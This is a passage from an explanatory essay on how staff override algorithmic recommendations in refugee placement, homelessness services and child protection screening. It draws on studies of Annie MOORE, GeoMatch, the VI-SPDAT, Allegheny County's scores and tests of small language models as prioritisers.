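Part of the weekly shortfall comes from how the researchers divided the capacity. An affiliate's share for a single week was often too small for a large family, so the software left many people unplaced. HIAS staff had regularly, and sensibly, exceeded an affiliate's share in one week and sent fewer people later, but the weekly test did not allow this.

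In the 2017 records, staff also departed from the agency's own service limits 38 times, in about 12% of cases, mostly by sending a family to an affiliate without support in the family's language. That count doesn't separate oversights from sensible exceptions, such as a town where a neighbour could interpret. Such exceptions did little for employment overall. With the limits switched off, the software would have broken them for about a fifth of the families but gained only five expected jobs in the whole year.

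More fundamentally, the backtest scores staff's placements using the model's own predictions, so it leaves out any benefit from staff acting on facts missing from the data.

### Keeping places for later arrivals

At first, HIAS used Annie MOORE to place one batch of arrivals at a time. Each batch took the best places available, so the most useful affiliates filled up early in the year. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) simulated this for 2016 and 2019. By the time half the refugees had arrived, the share of capacity left, weighted by its value for employment, was only 22% in 2016 and 17% in 2019.

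Their solution, which became Annie 2.0, charges each family for the places it takes up. The software maximises the sum of adjusted scores, each equal to

v_ij − n_i·p_j

where n_i is the number of people in the family and p_j is the employment that later families would lose if affiliate j had one place fewer. To estimate p_j, the software invents the rest of the year by drawing families at random from the previous six months' arrivals. It finds the best placements for them and calculates how much the total would fall without that one place. It then averages the results over several invented years.

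Suppose a couple arriving in October can expect 0.9 jobs in Fairview and 0.8 in Milton, and both have plenty of room now. Each place in Fairview is worth 0.1 of a job to later arrivals, while places in Milton are not scarce. The couple needs two places, so the adjusted score is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 for Fairview and 0.8 for Milton, and the software recommends Milton. That seems like a mistake to an officer looking only at this week's families. If she moves the couple to Fairview, they can expect to gain 0.1 of a job, but families arriving later can expect to lose 0.2. She can easily overlook that loss because those families aren't on her screen yet.

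In tests on HIAS data from 2014 to 2019, the new method achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of the year's arrivals, compared with around 90% for week-by-week matching. Week-by-week matching fell short of that ideal by 50 to 100 jobs in most years. Staff's actual placements did not fill the good affiliates too early, but still produced fewer predicted jobs than the new method. This comparison also assumes that the model's predictions are correct.

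The designers worried that showing only the ordinary scores would encourage staff to use up good places when they overrode a recommendation. Annie 2.0 therefore still shows the ordinary score as a number but colours each tile by its adjusted score, green if positive and red if negative. When an officer picks up a family on screen, the screen colours every affiliate by that family's adjusted score there, so she can look for the alternative that does the least harm.

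### Correcting the forecast

The year-round method depends on knowing how many refugees will come. Its default forecast is that arrivals will fill 91% of the capacity that agencies announce, but they filled 65% in 2017 and only 46% in 2018, after the first Trump administration cut admissions. The software would have kept good places free for families who never arrived, and would have lost its clear advantage over week-by-week matching.

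HIAS staff expected a harsher climate right after the November 2016 election and knew of concrete plans for cuts in January 2017, but the government revised the official capacities only in March. In the 2017 simulation, even that late correction raised employment from 95% to 97% of the best possible. Annie 2.0 now has a screen where staff can enter their own forecast. This uses their knowledge much better than moving families one at a time, because a single correct forecast improves every later recommendation.

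The suspension of US refugee admissions in 2025 was a more extreme shock of the same kind. Forecasts can't help an agency place refugees when none are arriving, and when arrivals resume, the agency's records of who found work where will be out of date.

### GeoMatch and the Swiss trial

The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford and ETH Zurich, developed a similar tool called GeoMatch, which also predicts employment and then optimises placements. *Location matching on shaky grounds* (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025) explains that GeoMatch scores a placement by the chance that at least one family member finds work, while Annie MOORE uses the expected number who do. Suppose two partners would each have a 50% chance of work in one town, while in another town one would have a 90% chance and the other 10%. Annie MOORE scores both towns at 1.0. GeoMatch scores the first at 75% and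 the second at 91%, if the two chances are independent, and so ranks the second higher.

In backtests on American and Swiss records, GeoMatch's placements raised predicted employment by roughly 40–70% on average, according to Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch*. The gain is relative, so a 40% increase on an employment rate of 20% would be 8 percentage points.

Global Refuge, formerly the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, began using GeoMatch in April 2023. Before that, its staff met every week to compare spreadsheets and binders on affiliates in more than 50 cities. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* quotes staff who found the tool much faster, though the lab is describing its own product. The first version gathered the information in one place and spread arrivals evenly across affiliates. Employment recommendations were to follow. An officer who rejected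 an early recommendation therefore gave up no predicted gain in employment, and may only have made the distribution slightly less even.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes the first randomised test, which took place in Switzerland. The country normally distributes asylum seekers among its 26 cantons at random under quotas, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to test algorithmic asylum placement* reported as the pilot began. From January 2020 to June 2023, the State Secretariat for Migration randomly gave half of the eligible cases a recommendation from GeoMatch and the other half an ordinary one. GeoMatch chose cantons to maximise total employment, subject to strict quotas for each nationality. As the title indicates, employment improved. This is better evidence than a backtest because the researchers followed what happened to real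 people.

Not every case ended up in the recommended canton, so the researchers also estimated the effect of being placed there. The usual method is to divide the effect of the recommendation on employment by its effect on placement. If GeoMatch's recommendations raised employment by 2 percentage points and raised the share of people living in the canton it recommended by 80 points (both numbers are invented), the effect of placement would be 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 points. This estimate applies to people whose placement depended on the recommendation. It can't show whether setting recommendations aside was wise, because the study randomized which recommendation each case received but not which recommendations were set aside.

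To study departures from the recommendations, researchers would need a record of each one and the reason for it. In the Swiss authorities' regular distribution system, staff can change settings and override the proposed canton, but the Swiss Parliament's *Statistische Analyse Asylverteilung* (2024) found that the documentation left out several important settings and the values staff had chosen. An outsider who saw an unexpected placement might therefore be unable to tell whether an officer had overridden the proposal or someone had changed a setting beforehand.

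### Wrong prediction or wrong aim?

Annie MOORE targets employment after 90 days largely because the US government assesses agencies on it, and because agencies have no systematic data on refugees' health, education or later earnings. Strasser Ceballos and Kern tested how much the choice of target matters. Using a survey of 5,889 asylum seekers in Germany, they simulated GeoMatch with two targets: finding work within three years, and being more socially active than the median respondent, judged by things like club membership and contact with other people. They trained the models on people who arrived from 2013 to 2015 and reassigned later arrivals among the 16 federal states.

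| Placement | Employed | Socially active |
|---|---|---|
| Actual (nearly random) | 15% | 28% |
| Optimised for employment | 31% | about 32% |
| Optimised for social activity | about 19% | about 44% |

Both versions improved both predicted outcomes, but they sent about 88% of people to different states. If all the states were the same size, two unrelated allocations would disagree 94% of the time, so the two aims led to allocations with very little in common. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the models predicted rather poorly and many people probably had similar scores in several states. The choice of employment measure seems to matter much less. In Trapp and colleagues' backtest, judging a family by its most employable member, or by its average member, usually reduced the expected number of jobs by only a few percent.

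How an agency should judge an override depends on why the officer made it. Suppose an officer moves a family to a town where they have cousins, although their predicted chance of finding work there is 10 percentage points lower. If she thinks the cousins will help the parents find jobs, she is correcting the prediction, and the agency can later check whether families with cousins nearby find work more often than predicted. If she thinks the family will be less lonely there, she is changing the aim, and the agency can't tell from employment data whether she was right. One way to distinguish these reasons is to ask whether she would still move the family if she knew the job prediction was exactly right.

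If the agency cares about both outcomes, it can give employment a weight of w and social life a weight of 1 − w. Suppose living near the cousins raises the family's chance of an active social life by 30 points. The move is worthwhile for this family if 30 × (1 − w) is greater than 10 × w, which is true when w is below 0.75. The officer would also have to count the loss to any family she displaces. Strasser Ceballos and Kern suggest that agencies consider an index covering several kinds of integration. The software could then make the trade-off for every family, including those whose cousins no officer hears about.

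### What the refugees want

Neither American tool uses families' preferences about where to live. Trapp and colleagues acknowledge the objection that refugees know best where they are likely to thrive, but neither the UN refugee agency nor the US State Department collected refugees' preferences. The researchers suggest a questionnaire before arrival about how families would trade off factors such as climate, crime, schools and city life. They also warn that people may withhold or distort their answers if they don't trust how officials will use them. Other researchers have extended both tools to include preferences, but have had to simulate the data.

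Two German projects start from preferences instead of predicted employment. Match'In asks asylum seekers in reception centres about work, housing, health and other areas of life, and lets them give one area double weight. It then describes each person's ideal municipality and ranks real ones by how closely they match it. Re:Match does something similar for Ukrainians who want to move to Germany, and in 2023 it matched 78 of them with six cities (Celeste, Ertl and colleagues, *Transition to Stability*, 2025). The project has held follow-up interviews with them, but because all of them were matched, their answers can't show how they would have fared elsewhere.

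Staff still need to override some recommendations even when people have been asked what they want. Match'In did not update its information about municipalities during its year-long pilot, so it could have recommended a town because of a language course that had since filled up. People may also tailor their answers when they know which municipalities are taking part.

Until agencies ask everyone, an officer will hear mainly from families who speak up or have someone to speak for them. If a request contains useful information, such as that a friend has offered the mother a job, the officer should treat that like any other private information. If the family only prefers Fairview, the officer can reasonably agree when there is room. When Fairview is full, another family that nobody has asked, and that may want to live there just as much, would have to go elsewhere.

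## Homelessness services in St. Louis: which households caseworkers treat as exceptions

The caseworkers in the main St. Louis studies worked without an algorithmic tool. Until 2014, the city's homelessness services had no formula for deciding what kind of help a household got, so caseworkers used their own judgment. Researchers later inferred the usual rule from the records and counted the decisions that differed from it. Because nobody had written the rule down, the findings depend on how accurately the researchers inferred it.

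### Inferring the usual rule

In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel and colleagues used records from 2007 to 2014 on households entering the homelessness system for the first time. Families and single people called a hotline, and 75 agencies provided the services. The study focuses on emergency shelter, which offers a bed for the night, and transitional housing, which offers a longer stay with support from a case manager. Transitional housing is scarcer and generally does more to keep people from becoming homeless again.

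The researchers described the usual rule with decision trees, flowcharts of yes/no questions that end in a prediction. They allowed at most four questions in a row, reasoning that busy caseworkers rely on rules of thumb. The tree for transitional housing predicted it mostly for men with a monthly income of up to $666.50 who had called the hotline before or were under 23, and also for women under 19. The tree for emergency shelter predicted it for most women who had called often relative to their waiting time, unless they earned more than $1,826 a month and came from an unsubsidised rental.

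These short trees matched 9,481 of 12,546 placements. The other 3,065, or 24%, were departures. In 688 of them, the trees predicted emergency shelter but the caseworker chose transitional housing, and in 749 the reverse happened. Pokharel and colleagues analysed these two groups, called "moved up" and "moved down" here. The remaining departures involved rapid rehousing or help to avoid losing a home.

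### Less vulnerable, and sometimes more likely to benefit

The researchers estimated how vulnerable each household was and how much it would benefit from transitional housing. They scored vulnerability with their own imitation of the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, adding points for factors such as chronic homelessness, a mental health problem or coming from prison. The benefit was the household's estimated chance of returning to homelessness after emergency shelter, minus its chance after transitional housing. If the chance was 45% after shelter and 30% after transitional housing, the benefit would be 15 percentage points.

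The researchers tested whether the 688 households that caseworkers moved up were unusual. They drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from all the households for which the trees had predicted shelter, and compared the real group's average with the random groups' averages. They did the same for the 749 households that caseworkers moved down, drawing from those for which the trees had predicted transitional housing.

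| Group | Vulnerability | Estimated benefit of transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up (688) | Lower than in the random groups | Higher than in the random groups |
| Moved down (749) | Lower than in the random groups | Typical (34th percentile) |

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers made exceptions only for less vulnerable households. That goes too far, because a group with a low average vulnerability score can still include some very vulnerable people. Pokharel and colleagues also conclude that caseworkers were good at spotting who would gain from the better service, which is impressive if true, because the caseworkers had no predictions to look at.

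It is also unclear whether the exceptions helped overall. The test compares each group with its own pool, but one household's place in transitional housing may come at another's expense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average benefit is 5 points among households with a prediction of shelter and 12 among those with a prediction of transitional housing. If caseworkers moved up households that would gain 8 points and moved down households that would have gained 12, the results would show the same pattern as the study, but each swap would lose 4 points. Judging the swaps on benefit rather than need requires comparing the benefit for households moved up with the benefit for those moved down.

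### What else could explain a departure

The statistical model behind the benefit estimates uses only recorded facts. Suppose a caseworker noticed that some young men with a certain kind of record were determined to keep their jobs, and gave those men transitional housing. The men might have done well anywhere, but the model would attribute their success to the housing and overestimate its benefit for all young men with similar records. Such errors could make caseworkers look better at choosing than they were.

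A departure may also have nothing to do with the caseworker's view of the household. The trees used 34 facts about each household but no information about vacancies. If every transitional place was full, a man the tree had matched to transitional housing would go to a shelter whatever his caseworker thought. Or he might have been offered a place and turned it down.

Other departures from the short trees may follow a longer rule. When Pokharel and colleagues gave the same 34 facts to a much larger model, its AUC was about 0.94 for both services, while the short trees averaged 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. The larger model had no private information either, so recorded facts must explain many of the decisions that the short trees missed. A caseworker who always considers a sixth or seventh fact is following a routine, even if the resulting decision is an exception to a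 four-question tree.

The researchers take this predictability as reassurance that caseworkers were not arbitrary, which is reasonable, but people can also apply an unfair rule consistently. The 34 facts included race, and the short trees used gender. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that men may have had priority for transitional housing because of problems such as addiction or disability, which would be a legitimate reason if it was the real one.

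### When to use a limited number of overrides

Caseworkers can't make exceptions without limit, because places run out, supervisors ask questions and each exception takes time. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues ask how someone with a fixed number of overrides should spread them out. In each period of their model, the worker sees a recommendation and knows how much an override would add to total welfare. Call that gain Δ. With probability a, the recommendation is already the best choice and there is nothing to gain. Let W(τ, k) be the expected gain from having k overrides left with τ periods to go. Then

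W(τ, k) = a·W(τ−1, k) + (1 − a)·E[max{W(τ−1, k), Δ + W(τ−1, k−1)}]

where E is the average over the possible positive gains. If there is nothing to gain now, the worker carries all k overrides forward. Otherwise, she either saves them or collects Δ and goes on with one fewer, whichever is worth more. So she should override when Δ is at least

W(τ−1, k) − W(τ−1, k−1)

which is what the override would be worth if she kept it.

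Suppose a worker has one override to use over two periods. In each period, using it gains nothing half the time, and otherwise gains 2 or 10 with equal chance. She has no reason to save the override in the last period, so its expected value then is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3, which is the threshold in the first period. She should therefore use the override in the first period for a gain of 10 but pass up a gain of 2, even though she may then end up with nothing. Her average gain under this rule is 4.75, compared with 4.5 if she takes the first gain of any size.

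Now suppose the possible gains are 5 and 7. Waiting is still worth 3 on average, but both gains exceed that, so she should use the override at the first opportunity. The average gain is the same in the two cases, yet she overrides in the first period half the time instead of a quarter, because the decision also depends on how the gains are distributed. Waiting is worthwhile if most exceptions help a little and a few prevent a disaster, but it has little benefit if they all help about equally.

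Multiplying all the gains by ten would not change the worker's decisions, because the threshold would also rise from 3 to 30. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, given certain assumptions about how gains vary. In their simulations of the two-period problem, a worker overrides in the first period about 35% of the time when gains are very even and less than 1% of the time when they are extremely uneven.

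The threshold also depends on how many overrides are left. With three periods to go and gains of 2 or 10, it is 4.75 for someone with one override and 1.25 for someone with two, so the person with two should accept a gain of 2. The threshold drops to zero in the final period, so an agency that gives workers a monthly quota should expect some of them to use their last overrides on small gains at the end of the month. This doesn't necessarily mean their judgment has got worse.

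In the model, the worker knows each gain exactly. A real caseworker might mistake a 2 for a 10 and have nothing left when a true 10 comes along. Pokharel and colleagues expect a similar threshold to apply to the caseworker's best estimate of the gain, but they leave that case to future work.

### Freed places and Mondays

The same paper also examines when caseworkers departed from their usual rule, this time using St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014. The researchers again inferred the rule with a short decision tree, then related each day's departures from it to the number of households that had left each service during the previous week.

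When more households than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers moved fewer households down. An increase of 4.4 exits (one standard deviation) was associated with 19% lower odds of moving a household down. If caseworkers normally moved down 20% of the households matched to transitional housing, they would move down about 17% after such a week. The odds of moving a household up were 10% higher, but the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1). Exits from emergency shelters had the opposite association. An increase of 5.7 exits was associated with 16% higher odds of moving a household down and 16% lower odds of moving one up.

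This fits the model, in which a vacancy makes an override easier, but it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers can't fill places that don't exist. Pokharel and colleagues argue that availability alone can't explain the pattern, because they compared households with the same predicted service. But the prediction ignores vacancies, so a full transitional programme would still produce more moves down. They acknowledge that the association can't distinguish their model from the general idea that discretion responds to scarcity, and they treat the association as a check that the model is consistent with the data.

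Departures were also more common on Mondays, with 24% higher odds than from Tuesday to Friday. The difference was clear for moves down but not statistically significant for moves up alone. The odds were 24% lower at weekends than on ordinary weekdays. They were also lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

In the model, people use overrides early when the gains are fairly even, but the researchers caution that staffing and intake could produce the same weekly pattern. Fewer people work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday. Households that have waited all weekend may also arrive in worse condition, making the usual rule suitable for fewer of them. An unusual mix of cases can raise the share of decisions that depart from the rule, though a higher number of cases alone can't. The findings therefore don't justify telling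 a manager that her staff are using up their discretion too early in the week.

### A questionnaire that ranks people

After 2014, St. Louis caseworkers could consult scores from the VI-SPDAT, a short questionnaire that combined earlier tools from the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions. *Street-Level AI*, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), reports its use in more than a thousand North American communities. The questionnaire has separate versions for single adults, families and young people. The questions for single adults include where they usually sleep, whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless, and whether they exchange sex for money.

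Certain answers earn points, up to a total of 17 (Vox, 2024). In Kawartha Lakes, Ontario, the help recommended depends on whether the total falls in the low band (0 to 3), the middle band (4 to 7) or the high band (8 to 17), according to the city's *Coordinated Access System* (2021). A single extra point can therefore move someone from the middle band to the high band.

A study summarised in the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Memo to Members* rated the VI-SPDAT's reliability as poor to questionable. The longer SPDAT, whose interviewers get more training, did better. Scores also agreed more closely when the same provider repeated the assessment than when different providers carried it out. A woman's place on the list may therefore depend partly on who interviewed her and whether she trusted that person enough to mention an overdose or a violent boyfriend.

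One study found that the youth version predicts who will return to homelessness, but another found that the version for single adults does not, according to a brief by the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022). The brief also reports that at least three studies found racial disparities in the scores. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the Markup, a non-profit newsroom, analysed more than 130,000 surveys in Los Angeles and found that white people got high scores more often than Black people.

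Data from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, make it less convincing that racial differences in average scores reflect real differences in need. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) compared VI-SPDAT scores with a later risk model that the county built from its own records. White single adults averaged 8.4 on the VI-SPDAT and Black single adults 7.5, although the two groups had similar scores on the risk model. Black and white clients with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to be enrolled in a housing programme, but overall 17.6% of white clients enrolled, compared with 14.5% of Black clients. Staff seem to have applied the score evenly, which carried its disparity into enrolment, so following the ranking more closely would not have helped.

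Hennepin County, Minnesota, dropped the questionnaire in March 2020. Its notice, *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* (2020), cited concern that the questions were needlessly traumatising and a study by the consultancy C4 Innovations, which concluded that the tool unfairly favoured white people. That December, OrgCode announced that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT and replace it with something better. The company kept the full SPDAT for planning people's services. According to the National Alliance to End Homelessness, OrgCode also complained that the evaluators had never consulted the tool's creators about its purpose.

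### Case conferences and other exceptions

Many communities let people change the ranking through a case conference, where staff from several agencies discuss clients by name. In some places, the practice is older than the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. The Hilton Foundation's *Coordinated Entry System* describes a pilot on Skid Row in Los Angeles in which providers met every week to discuss clients and decide which agency would take responsibility for each. They adopted the VI-SPDAT afterwards.

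Suppose a man with a score of 7 has just started dialysis and can't keep his appointments while sleeping outside. A nurse at the conference might persuade the group to house him before a woman with a score of 10. But the woman may have a serious illness that nobody there has heard about, and a conference favours clients whose caseworkers know them well and argue persuasively.

Some communities are trying to formalize such exceptions. Austin ECHO's *Medical Complexity Policy Recommendations* (2026), written for the homelessness system in Austin, Texas, includes a draft override policy for people on the housing list with health risks. A companion presentation by Austin ECHO (2026) lists Sonoma County, Louisville and Fort Worth among the places that use formal reviews and case conferences. Chicago, Hennepin County and others have redesigned the assessment itself to give medical needs more weight,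 which also helps people whose nurses miss the case conference.

Los Angeles will treat the score as only one of several factors in deciding who gets permanent supportive housing, according to a notice published by the City of Torrance. This gives staff more room to use what they know, but it makes overrides harder to count. If a person with a 9 gets a flat before a person with a 12, staff may have followed the rules by weighing another factor. The Markup's figures don't show how often staff set scores aside, only what scores people received.

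### Allegheny County's second score

The closest thing to override data comes from Allegheny County. In 2020 the county replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which uses county records on health care, jail, child welfare and other services. The original version predicted three events in the following year: a jail stay, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, and at least four emergency room visits. It combined the predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

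The software has little data on people who have barely appeared in the county's records. Caseworkers therefore have to ask a shorter set of VI-SPDAT questions when someone is new to the records, has recently arrived, has not lived in the county consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. They may also use these questions in other cases if they record the reason. Whenever they use them, the higher of the software's score and the VI-SPDAT score counts.

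Cheng and colleagues found 399 alternative assessments among 2,219 assessments of single adults, or 18%. The alternative score was higher, and so replaced the original, in 314 cases according to the paper's summary table or 370 according to its text. Most of these were not judgment calls, because the rules required the second assessment, but they still show how a built-in alternative to an agency's main score can change the result.

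The second assessment can raise a client's priority but never lower it, and the two scores had no correlation (−0.02), so simply getting a second assessment improves a client's chance of higher priority. If two unrelated scores were each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the higher one would average 7.15, compared with 5.5 for a single score. The real scores were not spread so evenly, and people with thin records may well need a correction. But the county has to be careful about who gets a second assessment. White clients got one about twice as often as Black clients (24.5% against 11.8%), largely because the county had less data on white clients.

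Among people with an alternative assessment, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of Black clients later enrolled in a housing programme. Among everyone else, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for chronic homelessness and other conditions that affect eligibility. However, the estimate had become less precise rather than clearly smaller, so it remains unclear whether caseworkers used the alternative assessment to favour white clients.

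Strict eligibility rules otherwise gave caseworkers little power to change someone's place on the list. After the switch, each extra point on the new score was associated with about 35% higher odds of enrolment, whereas there was no clear relationship before the switch. Pandemic policies changed at around the same time and may have contributed. Ordinary decisions still affected who got help, since staff removed people they couldn't reach and some clients turned down a place.

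A caseworker might also have had good reason to doubt the original score. It predicted hospital stays and jail, but its AUC for homelessness itself was only 0.54, hardly better than chance. The county's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* methodology report (2026) describes an update that added homelessness as a predicted outcome. This raised the AUC to 0.68, according to *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page on the tool, first published in 2023. Of the people with the top score, 58% later experienced homelessness, compared with 32% of everyone assessed. A caseworker who moved someone up the old list because she was sure he would end up on the street was correcting for a risk the score predicted poorly. With the new list, she should first check whether the score already reflects that risk.

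### Language models as prioritisers

Large language models could rank households without a purpose-built scoring system. *Street-Level AI* tests what happens if staff simply ask a model whom to put first, an approach the paper calls "vibe prioritization".

The study used ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier experiment with 458 members of the public. Eight models chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, and each answered ten times. When given only the basic facts, a model tended to repeat its answer for a given pair, but it favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. The public had been similarly inconsistent. When the models were given only predictions of who would become homeless again, their choices became consistent across pairs, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned towards the lower-risk household. Adding a risk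 prediction, which sounds neutral, can therefore push a model towards an aim that the agency has not chosen.

The other test used real St. Louis questionnaires from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep this private information on their own computers, Pokharel and colleagues used two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. They then repeated the whole process.

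The two rankings from the same model often had little in common. Their correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and from 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. Unanswered questions sometimes affected a household's rank, and the same living arrangement could help a household in one run and hurt it in another. Llama's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the VI-SPDAT, and DeepSeek's slightly positively.

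The VI-SPDAT is an unreliable questionnaire, so disagreeing with it doesn't show that a model ranked households badly. The disagreement may also reflect the prompt, which asked whom to prioritise for transitional housing, not who was more vulnerable. A model that favoured the households most likely to succeed there would rank many vulnerable people low. But neither the questionnaire's unreliability nor the prompt's wording explains why two runs on the same data disagreed.

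The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted who actually got intensive housing help. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama (two runs) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek (two runs) | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The top row is surprising because the city's official vulnerability score barely predicted which families and young people got the most help. Caseworkers may have often departed from the score, but the right kind of housing may also have been unavailable when a high scorer needed it. As with the earlier St. Louis records, telling these explanations apart requires data on vacancies.

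Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B were small and already dated at the time of the study, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. An agency considering a newer model could easily repeat the test by ranking the same households twice. If the order changes much, it makes little sense to ask when a caseworker should override the model, because the recommendation she rejects might not have appeared on another run.

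## Child protection in Allegheny County: what workers did when the score was wrong

Allegheny County also uses a score at its child protection hotline, and unlike in St. Louis, researchers know which score each worker saw. For more than two years, a software fault made some scores wrong without the workers knowing. Researchers could therefore compare how workers treated wrong scores and right ones. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores for an experiment would have been unethical.

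The workers were deciding whether to investigate families, so applying the lessons to aid requires care. Investigators' time is scarce, like flats and food, and some families get help they need. But a family can't refuse an investigator as easily as it can refuse a flat. The investigator visits the home, questions teachers and relatives, and may ask a court to remove a child. A charity that helps the wrong household mostly harms whoever was next in line, while a needless investigation also harms the family it was meant to help.

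### From a phone call to a decision

The county's hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and staff can't investigate them all. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. In most other cases, which mainly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. The screener has the caller's account and can look up county records on everyone the caller names. Reading all these records can take hours, as Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) wrote in describing the case for a predictive tool.

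The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, produces a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version, which used records of earlier contact with child protection, welfare benefits, criminal justice and mental health services. For each child, the tool scored the chance of removal from home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The screener saw only the highest score in the family. If a girl scored 15 for another call and 17 for removal, and her brother scored 9 and 12, the screen showed 17.

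Most scores come without a recommendation, but in the original version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a flag recommending an investigation. The flag was called "mandatory," but screeners could override it with a supervisor's approval.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool now predicts only removal within two years. They also report that since November 2018 it has recommended against investigating some low-scoring families without young children. Screeners can override that recommendation without special approval, so they can add an investigation more easily than they can drop one.

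### When the software lost a family's history

The fault occurred when the software looked up a family's records and mistakenly got a zero. A mother with three earlier referrals (the county's term for reports about a family) might appear to have none. Most of the resulting score errors were small, and the displayed score was more often too low than too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained the scores the tool should have displayed between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with those it did display. They excluded referrals that staff had to investigate by law, referrals about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% without a score, which left 11,802 referrals. A "correct" score here is one the software calculated from the right records, but it may still have been a poor prediction of what would happen to the child.

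Screeners clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but among families whose correct removal score was at least 18, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't follow it blindly, though:

| What the screen showed | Which referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | Around 30% |
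| Mandatory flag | All flagged referrals | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Flag should not have appeared | 57% |

If screeners had gone by the score alone, they would have investigated the first two groups equally often. The investigators, who didn't see the scores, also opened cases more often in the first group: for more than half of the families they investigated, compared with 15% in the second.

The flagged referrals provide evidence about overrides in the strict sense. Staff overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. They investigated the other 57% of families with a mistaken flag, though some may have needed an investigation because of what the caller said.

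Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score was too high, they treated the family differently only if the score was in the top range. This may be because a file can give clearer grounds for doubting a low score than a high one. A screener who finds two earlier removals in the file has an obvious reason to distrust a score of 12. A thin file is a weaker reason to distrust a score of 16, since the score might reflect something she missed.

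### How far a wrong score still swayed decisions

In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied what they call corrective overrides, in which workers reject a recommendation based on a miscalculated score. They analyzed 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, using a regression that accounted for the month, the worker, the type of allegation and the family's correct score.

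The table above compares families whose scores on the screen were similar. The regression includes the correct score, so it compares families who should have been shown with the same score and can indicate whether the error changed what happened to them.

A mistaken flag probably made an investigation more likely. It roughly doubled the odds, on top of the effect of the wrong score, which is enough to raise a 50% chance to about 67%. However, this estimate is imprecise and isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. There is clearer evidence that leaving out a flag lowered the odds, by about 20%, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 45%. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

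Workers overrode mistaken flags more often than other flags, but a mistaken flag still seems to have made an investigation more likely. A manager who looked only at the override rate would miss that effect on investigations.

Families whose displayed scores were too low had about 70% higher odds of being investigated than other families with the same correct score. Workers ignoring the scores completely would not explain this, because they would then have investigated both groups equally often. Seeing a low score is very unlikely to have made workers more worried, so the fault probably tended to affect families that already worried them for reasons that even the correct score didn't capture. Once investigated, these families had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened.

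Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the fault did not occur at random. Some of the gap between 60% and 30% in the table may therefore come from differences between the families rather than from workers' skill at noticing errors.

Among families that staff investigated, the odds of receiving services or having a case reopened were about a quarter as high for those with a mistaken flag, with other factors held constant. This suggests that mistaken flags led to some needless investigations. The comparison can't show how many of the overrides were right, because outcomes are known only for families that were investigated, a problem called selective labels.

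### What let workers notice

The screeners could work around the fault without knowing about it because they had heard or read the caller's account and could still see the family's correct history in the county's database. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to this information a key reason for the results. If an agency had removed access to the underlying records to save time, its staff would have had little besides the call to check the score against.

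The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. If it had shown "earlier referrals: 0", a screener might have spotted the mistake and reported it. Or she might have believed the zero and never opened the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their data can't show which is more likely.

They also suspected that learning the job before the tool arrived had helped. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with records from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 junior screeners who started later and 49 temporary ones.

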